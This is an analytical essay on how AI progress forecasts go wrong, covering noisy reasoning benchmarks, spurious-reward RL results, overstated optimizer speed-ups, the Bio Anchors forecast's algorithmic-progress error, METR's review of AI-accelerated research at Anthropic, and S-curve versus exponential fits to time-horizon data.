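### Reasoning gains within the noise

Noise of 5 points is realistic for some popular mathematics tests. The 2024 AIME competition has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and changed only the random seed, which determines a model's random choices. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest differences on the smallest tests. Moving one model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8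 points.

They then retested published models under the same conditions, running each model ten times on AIME. The models in the table all started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, and their developers trained them further with RL.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
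| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. FastCuRL gained much more on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones, which suggests its developers had partly fitted it to a familiar test. Of the models in the table, Hochlehnert and colleagues considered only DeepScaleR's improvement robust across benchmarks.

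A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With ten runs per model and a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a retest could easily miss a true gain of 3 points. STILL-3's gain of 6 points in 2024 is larger than variation between runs would usually produce, but its gain in 2025 was less than 2 points.

The results also depended on the starting model. RL raised the score of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-Math, from 64% to between 77% and 79% on a set of 500 MATH problems. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, sometimes did better. OpenThinker, trained this way, scored 26% on AIME 2025, compared with 7% for its starting model.

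A forecaster who concluded from the study in April 2025 that RL could improve models only slightly would have been badly wrong. The study covered small models trained by groups with modest budgets, and the leading companies were getting far larger gains from RL at the time.

### Rewards that carried no information

A gain can also be real but have little to do with the method that gets the credit. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-Math model with RL, replacing the correct rewards with worse and worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

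| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, and rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters as much. Correct rewards therefore added only 7.7 points over random ones. Without that comparison, researchers could have credited the whole gain to the information in the rewards.

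Training with random or wrong rewards nearly always failed on models from other families. Llama and OLMo models improved little, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that use very little correct information. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on others. Many researchers were testing RL methods only or mainly on Qwen, so they may have mistaken a property of one model family for the effect of a method.

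Shao and colleagues suggest that RL brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share with code to about 90% or more. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score by only 11.5 points. That is about half the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved too.

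Researchers still disagree about what it was. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning the model had seen test problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also describes a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, the correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

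*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors consider free of contamination, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to a safeguard in the training program that limits the size of each update, which can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards are meaningless. Contamination and the safeguard could both have contributed.

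### Faster training against a weak baseline

Apart from selection and noise, estimates may run too high because researchers compare a carefully prepared new method with a badly prepared old one. An optimizer is the rule that determines how training changes a model's parameters, and most developers of language models have used AdamW. Inventors of newer optimizers often claim that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

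In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, including AdamW, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that helped, and repeated this until no change improved the result much. They defined the speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new optimizer needed.

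No alternative optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were about 1.1 times as fast, and models trained with them did no better on ordinary tests. Training with Muon gave an average score of 66.98% over ten tests, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

Many of the twofold speedups claimed for new optimizers came from comparing them with a weak AdamW baseline. Several papers had used AdamW settings taken from GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in those settings, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a small model. They also found that the ranking of optimizers could change late in training as the learning rate fell, so comparisons made partway through were misleading. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar mistake with model size in 2020.

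These differences compound when a forecast of effective compute combines several methods. Three independent methods that each double training speed would together multiply effective compute by eight. If each method really speeds up training by a factor of 1.1, the combined factor is about 1.33.

#### Was the retest too harsh?

Wen and colleagues' forecast for Muon may have been too low. They extrapolated their results to a model with 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a steady advantage of about 1.4 times for Muon and two related optimizers on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The results differed because the 2025 paper used a better rule for adjusting the settings as models grow.

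Wen and colleagues also used smaller models to predict the best settings for their largest ones, but they checked the prediction with a full search at that size only for AdamW. If the predicted settings suited Muon less well, the comparison favoured AdamW, which is the opposite of the bias they set out to correct.

Some developers have since chosen Muon for large models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 as examples. The developers' choice doesn't show how large the gain is, but companies are unlikely to risk an expensive training run on an optimizer they expect to do worse.

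A method's measured advantage also depends on what researchers hold equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison that gave both optimizers the same amount of data. With the same training time, Muon still won on image models, but AdamW won on language models because Muon's own calculations took up more than half the time. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that better software can cut this extra time to below 10%.

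Even a real advantage in pretraining may disappear after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. The larger the model, the less data per parameter AdamW needed to overtake Muon. No single speed-up figure can describe Muon's effect, and a forecaster who uses one from a paper also assumes that paper's model size, amount of data and measure of success.

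### Changes to the Transformer

An older case concerns the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers had proposed many changes to it, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 changes on a model with about 220 million parameters, using the same software and training recipe. Most didn't improve the model. Narang and colleagues suspected that many of the changes had helped only in the software or experiments they were first proposed for.

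Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes (their count of 20 includes the unmodified model) and a model about five times as large. They trained each version on the same data with the same settings and compared average scores on 12 tests. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds.

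Of the 19 changes, six seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. But even if none of them had any effect, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would pass an ordinary significance test by luck. After a correction for this, only two of the six apparent improvements remained significant. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, had raised the average score by 0.9 points.

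Zhao and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of some changes, because they used settings chosen for the unmodified model. Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings, and the same may be true of network designs. One combination of changes made no clear difference in the smaller model but ranked first at 3 billion parameters.

The apparent effect also depended on the measure used. Replacing the Transformer's softmax function with a simpler function raised the model's loss by only 2.4% but lowered its average test score by 16 points. A forecaster who looked only at loss would have thought the change nearly harmless.

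### Habits of judgement

Psychologists and philosophers have described several habits that could make forecasters expect too much from any one method. The evidence that these habits affect AI forecasts is mixed, and almost none of it comes from experiments designed to test this.

#### The planning fallacy

In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished between two ways of forecasting a project: the inside view, in which people think through the steps of their own plan, and the outside view, in which they look at how similar projects turned out. The inside view tends to produce the planning fallacy, in which people expect to finish sooner than experience suggests.

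In METR's trial of AI coding tools, programmers expected the tools to save them time but took longer with them. A shared belief that AI tools save time explains the forecasts better than the planning fallacy does. Outside experts, who weren't doing the work, expected even larger savings. If the planning fallacy were the main cause, they should have been more cautious than the programmers.

Company timetables are a more natural place to look for the planning fallacy. Amodei's prediction about AI-written code was too early, at least on Taylor's reading, and events in 2025 moved more slowly than in AI 2027, a scenario worked out step by step. Both cases fit the planning fallacy, but they also fit other explanations, such as commercial motives or a wrong estimate of the starting point.

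#### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to the final goal. People who reason this way assume that the remaining steps will be like the first. Hinton's forecast about radiologists fits this well, because he treated progress in reading images as progress towards replacing the whole job.

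In mathematics, early success was a step towards much harder goals. Todd expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having original ideas, which is one reason he thought AI so unlikely to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". If OpenAI's proof holds up, the forecasters who worried most about the first-step fallacy were further off than those who extended the trend.

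The fallacy is hard to recognise in advance because AI made rapid early progress on a narrow task in both mathematics and radiology. Programs and experts can check many mathematical results, so developers can keep using the same training methods for the remaining steps, but much of a radiologist's job can't be checked this way.

#### Attention to the newest method

People may give a new method too much weight because it is widely discussed. The best evidence is the AI Digest survey, in which respondents cited the new reasoning models for SWE-bench Verified forecasts that turned out too high. But the same group underestimated the score on the hacking benchmark, so enthusiasm for reasoning models can't have raised all their forecasts.

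Researchers' attention has moved from one lever to another. They focused mainly on model size around 2020 and on reasoning from late 2024, and sparse autoencoders drew great interest in safety research. But this doesn't show that attention caused the errors. People also talk about a method because it is working, and in those cases the extra attention makes forecasts better.

### Who gains from high expectations

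AI companies can raise money and hire more easily when people expect rapid progress, and their investors profit if the companies' value rises. Academic researchers have a similar but weaker incentive, since a twofold speed-up is easier to publish than a 1.1-fold one.

Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with such an effect. The paper introducing the optimizer Soap tuned AdamW separately before comparing the two, and claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times, close to what the retest found. Papers that claimed a speed-up of 2 times had often used untuned settings for AdamW. Researchers who want their own method to win have little reason to spend weeks improving its rival. But they also know their own method best, so they could make the same error without wanting to exaggerate.

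Company leaders have the strongest motive to exaggerate, yet their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were fairly good. Todd considers those forecasts only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters, who have no comparable stake in AI companies, underestimated progress the most. Leaders see unreleased models and know their companies' spending plans, which may have offset much of the bias from their incentives.

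"A little" understates the error, though. Todd's rule allows a leader's "six months" to mean 18 months, which would make the event a year late. If AI capabilities double every four months, they double three times in a year, so someone who planned around the original date would have expected eight times too much by then. A one-year error hardly matters for a question about whether something will happen this decade.

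A forecaster's commercial motive is therefore a reason to check the forecast, but not to assume the opposite. Incentives can also push forecasts down. A critic known for doubting AI risks their reputation by conceding that a method works, and a company worried about regulation may prefer not to publicise a dangerous capability. Nobody seems to have measured how large these effects are.

### How the same causes make forecasts too low

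Selection can also make a useless method look harmful. If a sceptic picks out the worst result from the 20 useless methods, it will on average be a loss of about 9 points, and the sceptic may conclude that the method does harm. Striking negative findings therefore need retesting for the same reason as striking positive ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested an earlier claim that training models to reason makes their answers less varied, so that the models gain less from repeated attempts. The researchers found no consistent effect of this kind with up to ten attempts per problem.

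The outside view can mislead too, because forecasters must choose which past cases to use. A history of slow progress on hard problems would have supported the superforecasters' very low estimate for Olympiad gold, but it was a poor guide to a field where spending and methods were changing so quickly. Forecasters who focus on the newest method can also neglect an older one. In late 2025 many were focused on RL, and some had dismissed pretraining shortly before it began to produce large gains again.

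Claims about individual methods can be too high even when forecasts of overall progress are too low. Suppose researchers find a dozen improvements in a year and claim that each doubles training efficiency, when each raises it by only 10%. If the improvements are independent, together they make training 3.1 times as efficient, which is about the same as the estimated yearly gain from better algorithms. A forecaster who saw the claims fail and concluded that algorithms were hardly improving would miss a threefold gain every year.

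## Forecasting with several levers at once

A forecast can get nearly everything else right and still be far off if it misses a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. This happened to Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which combined several levers and forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would arrive in the 2050s. Scott Alexander, a blogger who also reviewed the forecast when it was new, argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that this date now looks about twenty years too late, even though most of the report's assumptions have held up.

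### How Bio Anchors reached its date

Cotra asked how much training compute AGI would need and how soon developers would have it. Her calculation has four main inputs:

- Compute required. Cotra averaged several guesses, giving more weight to the plausible ones. Most started from the computing power of the human brain, and one from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution.
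- Spending, or how fast companies would increase what they pay for training.
- The price of compute, or how fast a dollar would buy more of it.
- Algorithmic progress.

Multiplying the yearly growth factors for the last three gives the growth of effective compute. If that growth is steady, the waiting time is

years = log₁₀(compute required / compute available) / log₁₀(yearly growth of effective compute)

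GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ operations to train, and Alexander describes the remaining distance as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that also let AI systems speed up AI research. That moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer data and projections. The table shows the yearly growth factors that Alexander reports, except for the 2.8, which is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

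| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but did not account for companies also training for longer. They expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the later figure was 200%. This difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale.

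Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending growth to slow eventually. Davidson's full model gave 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it.

#### Where the 30% came from

Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much compute six models released between 2012 and 2019 needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. The newest needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by 68% a year.

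She then slowed this down, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do that for AGI. Her 30% a year corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

The next table gives the waiting time for each combination of inputs.

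| Algorithmic progress | Physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year | Physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's value) | 21.6 years | 17.9 years |
| 1.7-fold (her main source) | 18.0 years | 15.3 years |
| 3.0-fold (later figure) | 13.1 years | 11.7 years |

Correcting only the algorithms removes 8.5 years. Cotra's adjustment accounts for 3.6 of those years and her source for the other 4.9. Alexander attributes the source's share to the fact that measured progress varies about tenfold with task difficulty. Matching AlexNet was easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings, while the most advanced models still had much room to improve.

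None of this establishes that AGI will arrive around 2030. Although developers have now measured the growth rates, nobody knows from measurement how much compute AGI requires, and Alexander himself can't tell whether Cotra's average of the anchors was a sound estimate or a lucky one.

### Replacing a number with a range

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see which ones affect the answer. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them, but her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

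Suppose a forecaster in 2020 is 90% sure that the compute gap is between 10 and 14 orders of magnitude, and physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year. The ranges below assume normal distributions for the gap and the logarithm of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress | Middle date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.3-fold a year | 2042 | 2038 to 2045 |
| Fixed at 1.9-fold a year | 2037 | 2034 to 2039 |
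| Anywhere from 1.2-fold to 3-fold a year (90% range) | 2037 | 2032 to 2044 |

The last two rows have the same centre, but letting algorithmic progress vary makes the range about twice as wide. The wider range still narrowly excludes the 11.7 years that the corrected growth rates give, because physical compute also grew faster than Cotra expected.

Choosing a range that reached 3 would also have taken some imagination. Besides the AlexNet paper, Cotra had a colleague's summary of an older study of six fields, with halving times between 13 and 36 months, which convert to yearly factors of 1.9 and 1.26. A range taken straight from these sources would have missed the later figure, because none of them covered progress in large language models.

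Alexander is only partly right that the choice among biological anchors mattered little compared with algorithms. At 3.6-fold growth a year, a thousandfold change in the compute required moves the forecast date by 5.4 years, which is well over half the effect of correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress.

### What the early critics saw

Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research identified the problem with the range. According to Alexander, Hobbhahn expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and called the model overconfident because it used single fixed values for core inputs instead of distributions that could change over time.

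The blogger Nostalgebraist made a broader criticism, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. He thought the decisive guess was that chips would keep improving at the pace of Moore's law. Alexander thinks this was the wrong assumption to criticize, since AGI now seems likely to come before Moore's law breaks down. But Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that little research had gone into the figure for algorithms.

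Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new approach to AI that wouldn't fit a model of steady yearly gains in efficiency. He also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find one sooner.

Alexander replies that no such breakthrough has happened and that progress has stayed smooth and measurable. He thinks the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 changed the trend, but too little to explain Cotra's error. This slightly understates Yudkowsky's point, because much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and Cotra's formula had no separate term for either.

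But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show how much earlier the date should be, and a model like Cotra's can also leave out obstacles, such as a shortage of chips or money.

### When the levers grow together

Adding algorithms to a forecast requires estimating how much they contributed in the past, but nearly every input to AI has grown at once. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that in 2024 and 2025 US spending on AI compute grew more than 140% a year (a factor of about 2.4), computing capacity more than 200% (about 3), and quality-adjusted AI output more than 2,000% (about 21). Cheaper and more efficient chips would explain why capacity grew faster than spending. The remaining factor of 7, between capacity and output, depends on how they measure quality.

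*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) suggests that some algorithms help more at larger scale. If so, even perfect measurements may not cleanly separate the contribution of algorithms from that of compute. Suppose a new design improves a small model as much as doubling its compute would, and this multiplier doubles with every hundredfold increase in scale. In a model 10,000 times larger, the multiplier is eight. An analyst who compared only the largest models each year would record a fourfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody had invented anything since the first model.

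#### If compute slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat algorithmic progress as largely a product of compute. In their model the time horizon depends on effective training compute. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, and more slowly as good ideas become harder to find. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, the model settles into

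growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

- γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same.
- λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up the search for better algorithms.
- β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so fourfold growth a year is twice as fast as twofold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these numbers, about half of the growth in time horizons comes directly from training compute and the other half through algorithms.

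Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months and compute growth falls by half. In the model, the horizon then doubles every 14 months. A forecaster who assumes that algorithms will keep improving at their old pace would expect it to double about every 9.4 months. Over three years, the horizon grows sixfold in the model and 14-fold in the forecaster's estimate. If the model also includes human researchers as an input to algorithmic progress, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

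Time horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the trends alone can't show that one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share algorithms but differ in compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. They don't consider this decisive, because the evidence comes from only two families and the trend flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

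If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, the model forecasts that AI systems will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. If returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening suggests they might, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven. Extending the trend would then be far too optimistic.

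So far the model has forecast progress that is too slow. It started from a seven-month doubling time, and horizons have grown faster since. It also assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

Algorithmic progress estimated from the same data is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the figure that replaced Cotra's, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, that interval alone means it could take anywhere from 6 to 14 years to cover Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude.

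### Who or what sped up Anthropic?

Whether compute alone holds back algorithmic progress became a practical dispute in November 2026, when METR published a review of Anthropic that included an estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration. According to Infobae, METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers that figure very uncertain. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR says it is confident that the cause wasn't "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Rodriguez discusses other possible causes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the review. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough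 may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it lasted.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano dispute the cause of the acceleration. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much came from AI. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions other sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

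However, spending can explain an acceleration only if it grows faster than it did before. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, making progress 1.9 times as fast requires the logarithm of compute to grow 1.9 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 and that Anthropic's probably grew faster. If Anthropic's computing power had been growing fourfold a year, that growth would have had to rise to about 14-fold. Epoch AI's later figure for growth in Anthropic's spending was only fourfold, so compute alone is an unlikely explanation unless the company's earlier growth was much slower than estimated.

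METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle the matter either, because companies also use compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one version of their model that training takes only a tenth of the total. Growth in experimental compute could have accelerated even if growth in training compute didn't. AI agents also run on chips. If Anthropic buys more chips to run research agents, one analyst may credit the resulting progress to AI and another to spending. Both could be right, because the company needed the chips and a model good enough to use them.

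The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to about 1.5-fold. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its rivals. Mowshowitz, however, says the unreleased models METR saw rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, though the released models alone could be read that way.

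Interpreting evidence about Anthropic's programmers takes just as much judgement. The company reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that under every standard economic model he tried, this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

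The split between AI and other causes can affect when safeguards apply. Anthropic plans extra safeguards for when AI speeds up its research enough, in Rodriguez's words, "to make two years of progress in one". Suppose the company now makes 2 years of progress per year, up from 1, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI it would make 1.2 years of progress, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. If the total pace is 3 instead, the same 80% means AI multiplies it by about 2.1. Cotra, who now works at METR, reads the review as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

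Anthropic's redactions also keep outsiders from checking the 80%. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

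The evidence for an acceleration is fairly good, and the arithmetic on compute supports METR's explanation better than one based on chips alone. But a forecaster should use a wide range for AI's share of the acceleration. The cause matters most if spending slows, because progress would then fall back towards its old pace if money had caused the acceleration, but might keep accelerating if AI had.

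### What extra factors cost

Each added lever requires another estimate, and errors accumulate. Suppose a forecast multiplies five factors, and each is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. If all five estimates are too high, or all are too low, the product is wrong by a factor of 32. Extending the trend in the final quantity would be more accurate than multiplying the five factors if it were typically wrong by a factor of 3.

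Cotra's errors on physical compute and on algorithms both made her date later, so they added up instead of cancelling.

More inputs also give forecasters more chances to arrive at the answer they expected. Bio Anchors multiplies growth factors for spending, price and algorithms to get 3.6-fold growth per year, which would take 21.6 years to produce a trillionfold increase. Raising each of the three factors by 15% shortens that to about 16 years, and dividing each by 1.15 lengthens it to about 32. The two results are about 16 years apart, and a forecaster could defend each change as a matter of judgement.

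This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to recheck an input only when the result looks strange. Cotra gave a reason for assuming slower algorithmic progress and invited readers to disagree with it. She also published the original halving times next to her adjustment, so critics could see how much of the forecast depended on her judgement, and Crox could later replace the number without rebuilding the model.

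## Checking, discounting and scoring a forecast

A forecaster with enough adjustable inputs can reach almost any date, so the inputs need checks that don't depend on whether the answer looks right. Forecasters can test a curve on later data, discount a reported gain, compare it with past cases and other people's estimates, and score their forecasts against what happened. Each of these corrections can also make a forecast worse.

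### Testing a curve on later data

Nothing grows exponentially forever, but the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period. An S-curve with the same start and a ceiling of 200 is only 7% lower after four periods, at 14.9 instead of 16. After ten periods it is at 167, while the exponential has reached 1,024. Time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so we can't tell from early measurements which curve is right. METR warns that when only the early part of an S-curve is visible, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

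In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its Wharton School, fitted an S-curve to METR's data anyway. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used the 50% time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Their curve was

horizon = K × σ(a × release date + b)

where K is the ceiling and σ is the usual S-shaped function. The best fit put the midpoint, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025.

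METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Predicting 5 minutes for a model that manages 2 seconds adds about 25 square minutes to their total error, while a 10% miss on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256. The newest few models therefore determine most of the curve. The S-curve's error was 27 and the exponential's was 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they judged each curve on the same data they used to fit it. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

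Later data allow a rough test. Lee gives METR's horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. An exponential through those two points doubles about every 5.3 months. GPT-5 came out two months after the S-curve's midpoint, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. If the curve passes through 3 hours at GPT-5's release, its ceiling is therefore below 6 hours.

| | Exponential | S-curve | METR's estimate |
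|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6.6 hours | Under 6 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 16.5 hours | Under 6 hours | About a working week |

The last entry comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relies on a report by The Information. METR had added much longer tasks by then. Both curves were too low, the S-curve by much more.

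Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". That verdict was a little early, because METR didn't publish the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 until 20 February, and its wide interval began at about 5 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. A ceiling below 6 hours looked unlikely after that model, and later models made it untenable.

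Critics mostly overlooked Ge and colleagues' second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. They proved that multiplying several staggered S-curves gives roughly exponential growth until the last one flattens, so the trend continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. This model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the February result couldn't refute it. But METR's seven-month doubling, extended from GPT-5's 3 hours, reaches only about 9 hours by July. With reasoning already at its midpoint and base models levelling off, the second model leaves room for roughly one more doubling, which falls well short of a working week.

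*Position*, the version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, keeps the claim that the midpoint has passed and adds a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts. The call is sound, and the paper's own forecasts illustrate why it is needed.

#### How long a trend will last

Alexander, who reviewed Bio Anchors, discusses the Wharton case in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He adds United Nations projections of falling birth rates and energy forecasts of solar installations, two other cases in which forecasters kept expecting a trend to level off too soon. He agrees that trends end. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But he argues that a forecaster needs a reason to expect the end now, preferably from a model of what drives the trend. The curves in the Wharton paper depend only on release dates,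 not on spending, chips or algorithms.

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, under which the median remaining life equals the age so far. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of ending within the next t years of

t / (T + t)

If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the chance of it ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%. The faster trend that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 was only about two years old, so its chance of ending within another two was 50%. The rule's weakness is that the result depends on T, the trend's age, and the rule gives no basis for choosing which trend to extend.

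Alexander's examples also all err in the same direction. Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute gave a figure that was far too high.

#### Repeating the test

If a forecast is checked against only one or two later models, the result depends heavily on which models they are. Epoch AI was more careful in its study of whether progress had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve to results up to a cut-off date, measured how far each missed the later results, then moved the cut-off forward by one result and repeated the process. It chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after each cut-off, then checked whether dropping a few results would change the ranking. Several curves did about equally well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate.

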